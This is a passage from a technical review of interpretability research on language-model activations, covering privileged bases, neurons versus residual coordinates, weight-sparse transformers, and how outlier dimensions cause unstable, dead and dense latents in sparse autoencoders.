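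Related inputs can help even without labels. Suppose an encoder has recovered Gaussian variables up to a rotation, so that $h(z) = Qz$, and variable $i$ has correlation $\rho_i$ between the two views. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(z')\,h(z)^\top\big] = Q\,\text{diag}(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_d)\,Q^\top.$$

If the correlations all differ, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions of the individual variables. In language, pairing neighbouring tokens would separate slowly changing properties, such as topic, from quickly changing ones. If the correlations are all equal, as in the theorem on LeJEPA, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and gives no information about the variables' directions.

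The weights are another source of information about features. Each row of an MLP's input matrix is a direction that the model reads, however the activations are distributed. Even when the MLP's inputs are Gaussian, the values after the nonlinearity are not. For example, a ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input and a bias of −1.28 is active on only 10 per cent of tokens. A Gaussian residual stream can therefore produce sparse neuron activations, and an SAE trained on them would have sparse structure to learn.

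Gradients combine the weights with the activations, because they measure how much a small change in an activation would affect later layers. Suppose the activations are two independent standard Gaussians, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the next layer computes $3\,\text{ReLU}(u_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(u_2)$. The first output has gradient $(3, 0)$ half the time, the second has gradient $(0, 1)$ half the time, and both are otherwise zero. Adding the average of $gg^\top$ over tokens for the two outputs gives

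$$\begin{pmatrix}4.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are the two axes that the layer uses. If we rotate the activations, the gradients rotate with them, so the method finds the same directions in any coordinate system.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used this idea to build a method called the local interaction basis. The method first expresses the activations in terms of their principal components and drops the components with no variance. It then aligns the axes with the main directions of the gradients between neighbouring layers. The aim is for each new coordinate to affect only a few coordinates in the next layer.

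The method worked on two small networks, one trained on modular addition and one on image classification. In the first, it found groups of coordinates matching the separate frequencies the network used to calculate. But it failed on language models. It made interactions between layers only slightly sparser than principal components alone did in a one-million-parameter model, and no sparser in GPT-2. The researchers found no interpretable features in either model. They deliberately did not assume superposition, and suggest that a version allowing for it might do better. A basis can't have more directions than dimensions, so it would miss most features in superposition even if the gradients pointed to them clearly.

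## Reading single coordinates and neurons

If the residual stream has no privileged basis, its coordinates are no more likely than random directions to match features. Suppose representations in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and one feature shifts them by 5 along its own direction. A threshold on that direction separates tokens with the feature from tokens without it with 99 per cent accuracy. But a typical coordinate shifts by only $5/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.18$. Even the best of the 768 coordinates would shift by about 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 62 per cent. A classifier that combines all the coordinates still recovers the full shift, but inspecting them one at a time does not.

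This problem mostly doesn't affect MLP neurons, because their privileged basis doesn't depend on the residual stream's coordinates. Training without Adam may therefore remove the residual stream's privileged basis without making neurons harder to interpret. A penalty that encourages rotation symmetry could directly make neurons harder to interpret only if researchers applied it to the neurons' own activations.

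### Coordinates, neurons and random directions compared

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared several sets of directions in GPT-2. For each linguistic concept, Kearney took 5,000 tokens with the property and 5,000 without it, and projected their residual vectors onto every direction in a set. The set's score for that concept is the accuracy of its best single direction at the best threshold, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the residual stream just before the MLP in layer 6.

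| Concept | Neuron input directions | Neuron output directions | Coordinates | Singular vectors of the representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 89% | 79% | 63% | 63% |
| Plural noun | 91% | 91% | 72% | 68% |
| Past-tense verb | 92% | 90% | 71% | 71% |
| Part of a noun phrase | 85% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Adjective | 85% | 80% | 72% | 67% |
| Third-to-last token in a sentence | 63% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

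The neurons' input directions, the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$, did best for every concept here except plural nouns, where they tied with the output directions. There are four times as many neurons as coordinates, which gives neurons more chances to match a concept, but this advantage is small. If all the directions were random, quadrupling their number would raise a best accuracy of 72 per cent to only about 74 per cent.

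The output directions may do well because many neurons write along nearly the same line they read from. Kearney found neurons that strengthen a component already in the residual stream and others that erase it. Labelling such a neuron by the texts that activate it would show what it responds to, but not whether it strengthens or erases that information.

Kearney didn't test random directions, but De Varda and colleagues found that coordinates were only slightly better than random axes. Residual coordinates therefore seem to have a small advantage over random directions, and neurons seem to have a much larger advantage over coordinates.

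Even so, most features may not lie on single neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an SAE trained on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. For nearly every SAE feature, the weights over the neurons had a much higher kurtosis than random weights would, which confirms that the neurons form a privileged basis. But excluding features that almost never fired, only 4 per cent of features were mostly on one neuron, another 4 per cent were mostly on two to ten, and the other 92 per cent were spread more widely. Noise in the SAE could make features look more spread out than they are, but the result suggests that a privileged basis isn't enough to make features readable from single neurons.

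### Reading features from signs

In *Bag of Dims*, a 2026 paper from Amazon Web Services, Nalagatla makes the much stronger claim that each residual coordinate works as an independent binary register, with its sign encoding meaning and its magnitude encoding confidence. If so, researchers could read features directly from the coordinates, without training an SAE or a classifier.

The method starts by running every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and storing the resulting vector from one layer. For each of 175 categories, such as animals, emotions or programming terms, Nalagatla chose 50 example tokens. Each coordinate $i$ then gets a score,

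$$\text{AUC}_i = \frac{1 + |p_i - q_i|}{2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the examples with a positive value on that coordinate and $q_i$ is the share in the rest of the vocabulary. AUC is the probability that a random member of the category ranks above a random non-member, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coordinates that score at least 0.75, with their expected signs, form the category's prototype. A new token's score is the fraction of these coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

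Nalagatla tested whether the model uses these patterns by reversing a category's signs at a late layer while the model was running, without changing the magnitudes. The table's last column shows how much this changed the output scores of the category's words, across five categories per model.

| Model | Best single coordinate (AUC) | Sign prototype (AUC) | Change in output scores after reversal |
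|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.980 | −10.1 to −13.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.772 | 0.975 | −19.1 to −24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.993 | −1.9 to −7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.978 | +1.2 to −9.0 |

The reversal suppressed the category in most cases. Forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs had much less effect. Flipping the same number of random coordinates also had much less effect, although it lowered the scores by up to 4.3.

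A trained linear classifier reached a mean AUC of 0.9997, compared with 0.981 for the sign method. Among coordinates with an AUC above 0.7, the classifier's weight had the expected sign 99.9 per cent of the time. Nalagatla concludes that learning a rotation adds almost nothing.

The prototypes were less accurate on ordinary text, with mean AUCs of 0.72 to 0.86 in the three models tested. They probably used a lower threshold than the stated 0.75, because in Gemma an average of only 1.7 coordinates per category reached 0.75, too few to give the prototypes a mean AUC of 0.975.

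### Would random axes work as well?

Nalagatla compared the results with untrained models, random sets of example tokens, permuted signs and shuffled weights. These controls show that the patterns come from training and relate to the categories. However, the paper lacks the random-rotation control needed to show that the coordinate axes matter.

Signs carry information about direction in any basis. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, the probability that they have the same sign along a random axis is

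$$P(\text{same sign}) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

The projections of two vectors onto a random axis differ in sign only if the hyperplane perpendicular to the axis passes between the vectors. This happens with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so we can estimate the angle by counting sign agreements over many random axes.

With thousands of axes, the estimate is precise enough to detect weak similarities. Two unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions have the same sign on 50 per cent of the axes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If a category's tokens have a cosine of 0.1 with the category's direction, they match its sign on 53.2 per cent of the axes on average, which is enough to distinguish them from tokens that point in random directions with an AUC of about 0.99.

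The scores of the best single coordinates are also close to what random axes would give. If random pairs of tokens have an average cosine of 0.2, pairs from the same category have 0.33, and the values along each axis are Gaussian, the best of 2,560 random axes would have an AUC of about 0.78. Nalagatla's averages for the two models with 2,560 coordinates were 0.772 and 0.801.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the evidence:

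- **Prediction from signs alone.** When Nalagatla replaced every magnitude in the final representation with 1, the correct token stayed among the top five in 60 to 93 per cent of cases. But a vector with Gaussian coordinates has a cosine of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with its own sign pattern, so signs preserve most of the direction in a random basis too.
- **Independence.** The signs of two coordinates shared less than 0.006 bits of information on average. For Gaussian values with a small correlation $r$, the shared information is about $0.29r^2$ bits, and the average $r^2$ between random axes is about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$. An effective dimension of 200 would give 0.0015 bits, close to the 0.0014 in Qwen 3.5-4B.
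- **The trained classifier.** A linear classifier can learn any direction, so it isn't restricted to the axes. Its weights should usually have the same signs as the differences between category members and other tokens, whichever basis is used.
- **The sign reversal.** Reversing many signs at once is a large move along one direction. If a pattern covers 900 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the reversed vector lies at about $-0.8\sqrt{900} = -24$ along the pattern's direction, where a random vector would lie within 1 or 2 of zero. Forcing the signs toward the pattern is a much smaller edit, because most of them already match.

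Nalagatla's own results also count against reading coordinates one at a time. Reversing a single coordinate or a small group had no effect until about 200 to 500 coordinates were reversed together. In an unsupervised search of Qwen 3.5-4B, the average feature involved about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates, whereas a feature that lay on an axis would involve only one.

The paper also argues that models don't need superposition because $D$ coordinates offer $3^D - 1$ possible sign patterns. But patterns that share coordinates can require opposite signs on them, so one token can't match both perfectly, which is the interference expected under superposition.

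A random-rotation control would be easy to run on the stored vectors, but the experimenter should subtract the average vector before rotating. Each token was processed alone and therefore came first in its text, where massive activations usually appear. Rotating the vectors without subtracting the average would spread such a value over all the axes, where it could determine the sign of most coordinates. The original coordinates could then appear better than the rotated ones simply because they confine the outlier to a few places.

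The method may still be useful as a classifier that needs little compute. On one layer of Gemma 3-4B, its prototypes had a mean AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single latent of an SAE with about 16,000 latents. But each prototype combined about 200 coordinates chosen with labelled examples, whereas the SAE learned its latents without labels. A classifier trained on the 20 best latents reached 0.958.

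### What the activation function contributes

In a transformer, the optimizer, the normalisation and the activation function can all favour particular axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained much smaller networks, autoencoders that compress and reconstruct images, using gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation. This left the activation function as the only intended source of a privileged basis.

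The method tests whether representations cluster around that basis. It takes two of the privileged directions, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and turns a unit vector $b(\theta)$ through the plane that contains them. At each angle, it measures the fraction of the $N$ representations that point nearly the same way:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{x : \frac{x\cdot b(\theta)}{\lVert x\rVert} \geq \epsilon\right\}.$$

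With $\epsilon = 0.9$, this counts vectors within about 26 degrees. If representations cluster around the privileged directions, $f$ peaks at those directions and falls between them.

Bird used a version of tanh that acts along a chosen set of axes instead of the neurons' own. After training, the representations clustered along the chosen axes, or sometimes midway between them, rather than along the neurons' axes. The layer Bird measured had no activation function before it, so the function's limited output range couldn't have produced the clusters directly, and they formed because training had adapted the earlier weights to the later function.

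In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that favours no axes:

$$f_{\text{coord}}(x)_i = \tanh(x_i), \qquad f_{\text{sym}}(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Ordinary tanh and its rotation-symmetric version agree for inputs along an axis but differ elsewhere. Ordinary tanh turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0.995, 0.762)$, which changes its angle from 18 to 37 degrees. The rotation-symmetric version shortens the vector but keeps its angle.

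Bird trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the rotation-symmetric version, all on the same image dataset, and examined a layer of 18 neurons. The representations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with the symmetric version. Deeper networks with the symmetric version formed some clusters, but these didn't line up with the axes. A comparison using Leaky-ReLU, a variant of ReLU that, unlike tanh, doesn't limit the size of its output, gave similar results.

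These experiments provide good evidence that an activation function can create axis-aligned representations by itself, without Adam, but they don't establish how common such alignment is. Bird counted how often a representation lay close to a plane containing two axes. With ordinary tanh, the count rose from about 2,000 to 200,000 during training, and Bird infers that the great majority of representations had aligned. But a vector along one axis lies in 17 of these planes, so it can be counted 17 times. About 12,000 of the 50,000 training images could therefore produce the same total.

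The results also apply more naturally to MLP neurons than to the residual stream, because a learned matrix separates the residual stream from the activation function. In preliminary results, Bird found that clustering was associated with higher reconstruction error, so a basis that helps interpretation may worsen performance. Neither paper tested language models.

### Strengthening the basis on purpose

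Some researchers have tried to make neurons more interpretable by giving features a stronger reason to align with them. An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. It replaces the MLP's usual activation function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x),$$

so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Suppose an MLP has four neurons. The input $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$, so a feature on one neuron keeps 95 per cent of its strength. The input $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ has the same length but becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is only a quarter as long. The model therefore has an incentive to put important features on single neurons.

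In blinded tests, the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 30–40 per cent to 40–60 per cent, depending on model size. SoLU alone made predictions worse, but adding a LayerNorm after it restored performance. The LayerNorm may also undo part of the intended effect, because it can enlarge weak values again and so preserve features that are spread over many neurons.

Weight-sparse transformers go further by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After each optimizer step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations so that only about a quarter were nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

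Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives even the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating the stream by $Q$ turns a sparse matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ into $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, which generally has few zeros, so the rotated model would break the limit. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which discourages spreading a feature over many of them.

Coordinate kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of sparser activations. In a weight-sparse model, high kurtosis may therefore reflect features that lie on single coordinates, whereas in an ordinary model it may come from a few outlier dimensions that carry little information about the text.

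Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple coding tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections that could perform it, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

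Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores the result in a single residual coordinate. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in such models have a consistent role across all kinds of text. They removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. The rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, cover no more than half of the text, and keep working on new text.

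By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights were interpretable in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6 per cent in a second sparse model, trained on children's stories. The figure was 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short description. Some may have roles too complicated for a simple rule, and others have effects too small to measure reliably.

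The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need much more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as for ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser also worsens predictions unless the model becomes larger. The researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and on harder tasks some features were still spread over several neurons.

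Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and the ordinary model's. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

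## How outlier dimensions distort sparse autoencoders

The effect of outliers on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on how large they are and whether they vary between tokens. It makes little difference that they fall on single coordinates, because an SAE doesn't depend on the coordinate axes. In the earlier worked example, the coordinate fixed at 100 adds only an offset, while the one that switches between +100 and −100 adds only variance. The offset and the variance harm SAEs in different ways, and centring the activations fixes only the offset.

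### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan studied the second case by training SAEs several times on the same activations from each model, changing only the random seed. They used the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B, four sizes of Pythia, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They centred the activations before training. Each TopK SAE had four times as many latents as the model had dimensions, with up to 64 active per token.

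They ranked the latents by importance, meaning how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that latent to zero in the SAE's output. They counted a latent as shared between two runs if the second run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, although these should be the easiest to find again. Among 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 had no match. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 holds the smallest share of the variance, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 had a match. The problem is confined to the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, more important latents were slightly more likely to have a match.

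Geometry explains why the runs disagree. Suppose a token's component along PC1 is $a v$, where $v$ has length one. A single latent with direction $v$ and strength $a$ reproduces it exactly. But so do two latents with the directions

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel:

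$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_1 + d_2) = a v.$$

Both $u$ and $\theta$ are free, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their size, so it does not favor any of these solutions. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees and two runs choose perpendicular directions for $u$, a latent from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with a latent from the other.

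Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of the latents that were ever active. At most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recurred in another run.

The same geometry explains why tiles rank as important. Their importance score mostly measures the damage done when removing one latent leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled. At 60 degrees, each of the two latents has strength $a$, so setting one to zero removes half of the PC1 component and leaves a sideways component of $0.87a$. At a massive activation, $a$ is very large, and the model receives a large value in a direction where it normally has a small one. In GPT-2, removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent raised the loss by 97.5 per cent as much as removing the whole latent.

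An L1 penalty can break the tie in favour of the aligned latent, which has a total strength of $a$, whereas the pair has $a/\cos\theta$, or $2a$ at 60 degrees. Adding this penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the older design, had recurrence rates of 95 to 100 per cent in all eight models tested. TopK avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but loses this benefit.

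With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72 per cent of them recurred. The two-latent example suggests that the penalty would instead replace the tiles with a single latent along PC1. The penalty can also fail badly. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited the size of the gradients, only 53 latents were ever active at the same penalty strength, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

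### How a high score hides a large error

Researchers usually judge an SAE's reconstructions by the share of variance they explain. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, $e_1$ the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and $e_2$ the unexplained fraction of the rest. The total unexplained fraction is

$$e_{\text{total}} = w\, e_1 + (1-w)\, e_2.$$

SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so $e_1$ is close to zero and

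$$\frac{e_2}{e_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

For GPT-2, with $w = 0.97$, the error outside PC1 is therefore about 33 times as large as the reported total. On new text, $w$ was 0.9685, which gives a ratio of 31.7, the same as the measured ratio.

| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
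| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but failed to explain a third of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). Most of the information about the text lies outside PC1, and there these SAEs did the worst of the five, despite explaining the largest share of the total variance.

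Publicly released SAEs vary in how much this affects them. Delisle and Tan found median ratios of about 2 for Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, and 1.02 for Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues scale each vector to length one before encoding it, so a few very long vectors get no more weight than the others. The ratio for their GPT-2 SAEs was 1.03, but it was 10.9 when Delisle and Tan measured one of these SAEs on the original, unscaled activations.

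Excluding the longest vectors also works, as long as the SAE is not later applied to them. In Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, the median ratio was 99 over all tokens, but about 1.03 in most layers after the researchers excluded the longest 0.8 per cent of vectors. However, when they trained their own GPT-2 SAEs without such vectors and then replaced all of the model's activations with the SAEs' output, the prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for SAEs trained on all vectors.

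### Training around PC1

The repair that Delisle and Tan propose is to remove PC1 before training and add it back afterwards. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $p = v\,\big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)$ is the token's PC1 component, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \mu + p + \text{SAE}(x - \mu - p).$$

PC1 bypasses the SAE, so the SAE never has to represent it, but the model still receives it. With the bypass, the recurrence of the top 50 latents rose from 5.5 to 73 per cent in GPT-2, from 39.5 to 94.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6 to 99.5 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

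The bypass also improved reconstruction outside PC1, by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. At tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. At ordinary tokens, those for Qwen-2.5-7B still used about 27 this way, compared with 3 in GPT-2, which probably explains Qwen-2.5-7B's larger improvement.

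However, the bypass didn't make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible in most models. In GPT-2, 47 per cent of all latents recurred before the bypass and 44 per cent after. Classifiers that used 20 latents to judge sentiment or topic also stayed about as accurate. Outside Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass therefore mainly helps researchers better choose which latents to study.

That choice can greatly affect whether edits to latents work. In one test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B to change whether "is" or "are" was the more likely verb. The edits worked 37.5 per cent of the time when latents were chosen with the bypass, and never when they were chosen with the ordinary ranking.

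An existing SAE can get most of this benefit without retraining if the ranking excludes any latent with at least 1 per cent of its squared length along PC1. In the same test, this raised the success rate from zero to 32 per cent. In GPT-2, where the massive activations are mostly at the first token, ignoring that token when ranking the latents raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 5.5 to 70 per cent.

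### Latents that never activate

A large common offset harms a sparse autoencoder before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studied dead latents, which never activate on any token. A dead latent receives no gradient through its own weights, so training can't easily revive it.

At the start of training, each latent has a random encoder direction $w_i$ of length one, and the biases are zero. Its value before the ReLU is

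$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token, while the second varies. If the first is negative enough, the second can never lift the total above zero. Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset relative to the variation with

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the first term has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across latents. The second has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens from a Gaussian, the largest value is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations above the mean. A latent is therefore dead if its constant term is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, and the share of latents for which this is true is

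$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $t$. The number of dimensions cancels out.

If $\gamma = 10$, the share of latents that are dead from the start is $\Phi(-0.426) \approx 0.335$. If $\gamma = 1$, it is about 1 in 100,000. The share can't exceed one half, because half of all random directions have a positive constant term. For the example with one coordinate fixed at 100, $\gamma$ is 3.2 and the formula gives 9 per cent. If the coordinate is +100 or −100 equally often, the mean is zero and the formula predicts no dead latents.

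TopK increases the number of dead latents because a latent must also be among the $k$ largest on at least one token to stay alive. When the offset is large, nearly the same few latents are selected on every token. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the predicted share of dead latents is $\Phi(2.42 - C/\gamma)$, which is 98 per cent at $\gamma = 10$.

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with SAEs at initialization in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for the ReLU formula and 0.89 for the TopK formula. In some layers the ReLU formula predicted too many dead latents, because heavy-tailed activations occasionally produce a value large enough to activate a latent that the formula counts as dead.

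Some dead latents revive during training. Those that are dead only because TopK selects other latents revive fairly quickly, as training reduces the values of the selected ones. Latents whose values are always negative revive only once the SAE's bias has learned the mean, which can take a very long time. At a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, Adam needs about a million steps to bring a bias to 100. In experiments on synthetic data, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps when $\gamma$ was at least 30.

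Subtracting the mean, or starting the bias at the mean, removes the constant term. At initialization, this reduced dead latents from 83 per cent to almost none in ESM3, a protein model, and from 98 to under 5 per cent in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Centring also helped SAEs capture more known biological concepts. In ESM3, an SAE with 8,192 latents captured 127 of 187 concepts with centring and 73 without it. Even a centred SAE a quarter of that size captured 100.

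Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models in their comparison, so the harm was mostly to SAEs trained on protein and vision models. But the only language models they compared were GPT-2, ModernBERT (a recent relative of BERT) and Pythia models with at most 410 million parameters.

Average cosine similarity gives a rough idea of which other language models might be at risk. If all vectors have length one, the average cosine $A$ equals $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and the total variance is $1 - A$, so

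$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{A}{1-A}}.$$

Ethayarajh measured an average cosine similarity of 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers, which gives a $\gamma$ of 1.2 and almost no dead latents at initialization under the ReLU formula. Holmström and colleagues found an average of 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 10. If that average holds for single tokens in the layer under study, an uncentred SAE would start with a third of its latents dead, even before any TopK competition. Many language-model SAEs avoid this because their designers, including Gao and colleagues, already centre the activations.

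Centring can't help when the remaining variance lies along very few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 per cent of the variance, and 73 per cent of latents were dead at initialization even after centring. Only latents aligned with those few directions had activations large enough for TopK to select. Whitening the activations removed these dead latents too.

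### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some latents, by contrast, are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. An SAE is supposed to find sparse features, so some researchers have treated dense latents as training errors and added penalties to remove them.

To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions its dense latents span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as usual. The activations must therefore contain something that varies at a large share of tokens.

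Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. For several groups of dense latents, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers could identify the quantity:

- **Position.** Some latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- **Current topic.** Some pairs switch when the text moves from one subject to another, but the subjects differ from text to text. In one text, a pair separated healthcare from press conferences.
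- **Confidence.** One pair in layer 25 closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token.
- **First letters.** About a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25 raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- **Word type.** In early layers, some latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

The confidence latents affect the output through the same rescaling as outlier dimensions. They lie mostly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so they have little direct effect on the scores. But a larger component along these directions makes the final RMSNorm shrink everything else, which brings the scores closer together and makes the model's predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the component, the predictions became more certain, and this effect was much weaker when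 they held the normalisation factor fixed.

Labelling topic latents in the usual way, by the texts that activate them most, would be misleading. The researchers increased one latent of a pair while the model was writing, and a second language model judged which latent's subject the new text matched. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts.

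The study explains fewer than half of the dense latents it found. One unexplained type is a pair of latents that reconstructs most of PC1 in Gemma-2-2B. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that an SAE may learn the right set of dense directions but the wrong axes within it. The tiles are an extreme case, because PC1 is a real direction in the activations even though most of the latents that reconstruct it arose by chance in one training run.

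### What deleting dominant directions would lose

PC1 carries little information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on GPT-2's activations, averaged over the tokens of each text. Average accuracy was 80.0 per cent both with and without PC1. With PC1 alone, it was 38 per cent, barely above the 35 per cent expected from guessing.

The model itself depends much more on PC1. The researchers replaced each token's PC1 value with the average over all tokens, or with the average for tokens at the same position, and measured the prediction loss.

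| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Doing the same to a random direction raised the loss by no more than 0.013. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B therefore depend on PC1, but a token's position is enough to supply the value they need. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the value also depends on something other than position.

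Removing PC1 from an SAE's input is therefore fairly safe if it is added back for the model afterwards. There is little reason to remove more directions. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 4 to 86 per cent, and removing up to 49 further components never raised it above 90 per cent. Removing every direction with a dense latent would do much more harm, because the SAE would then miss signals such as position, the current topic and the model's confidence.

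### Scoring by direction instead of length

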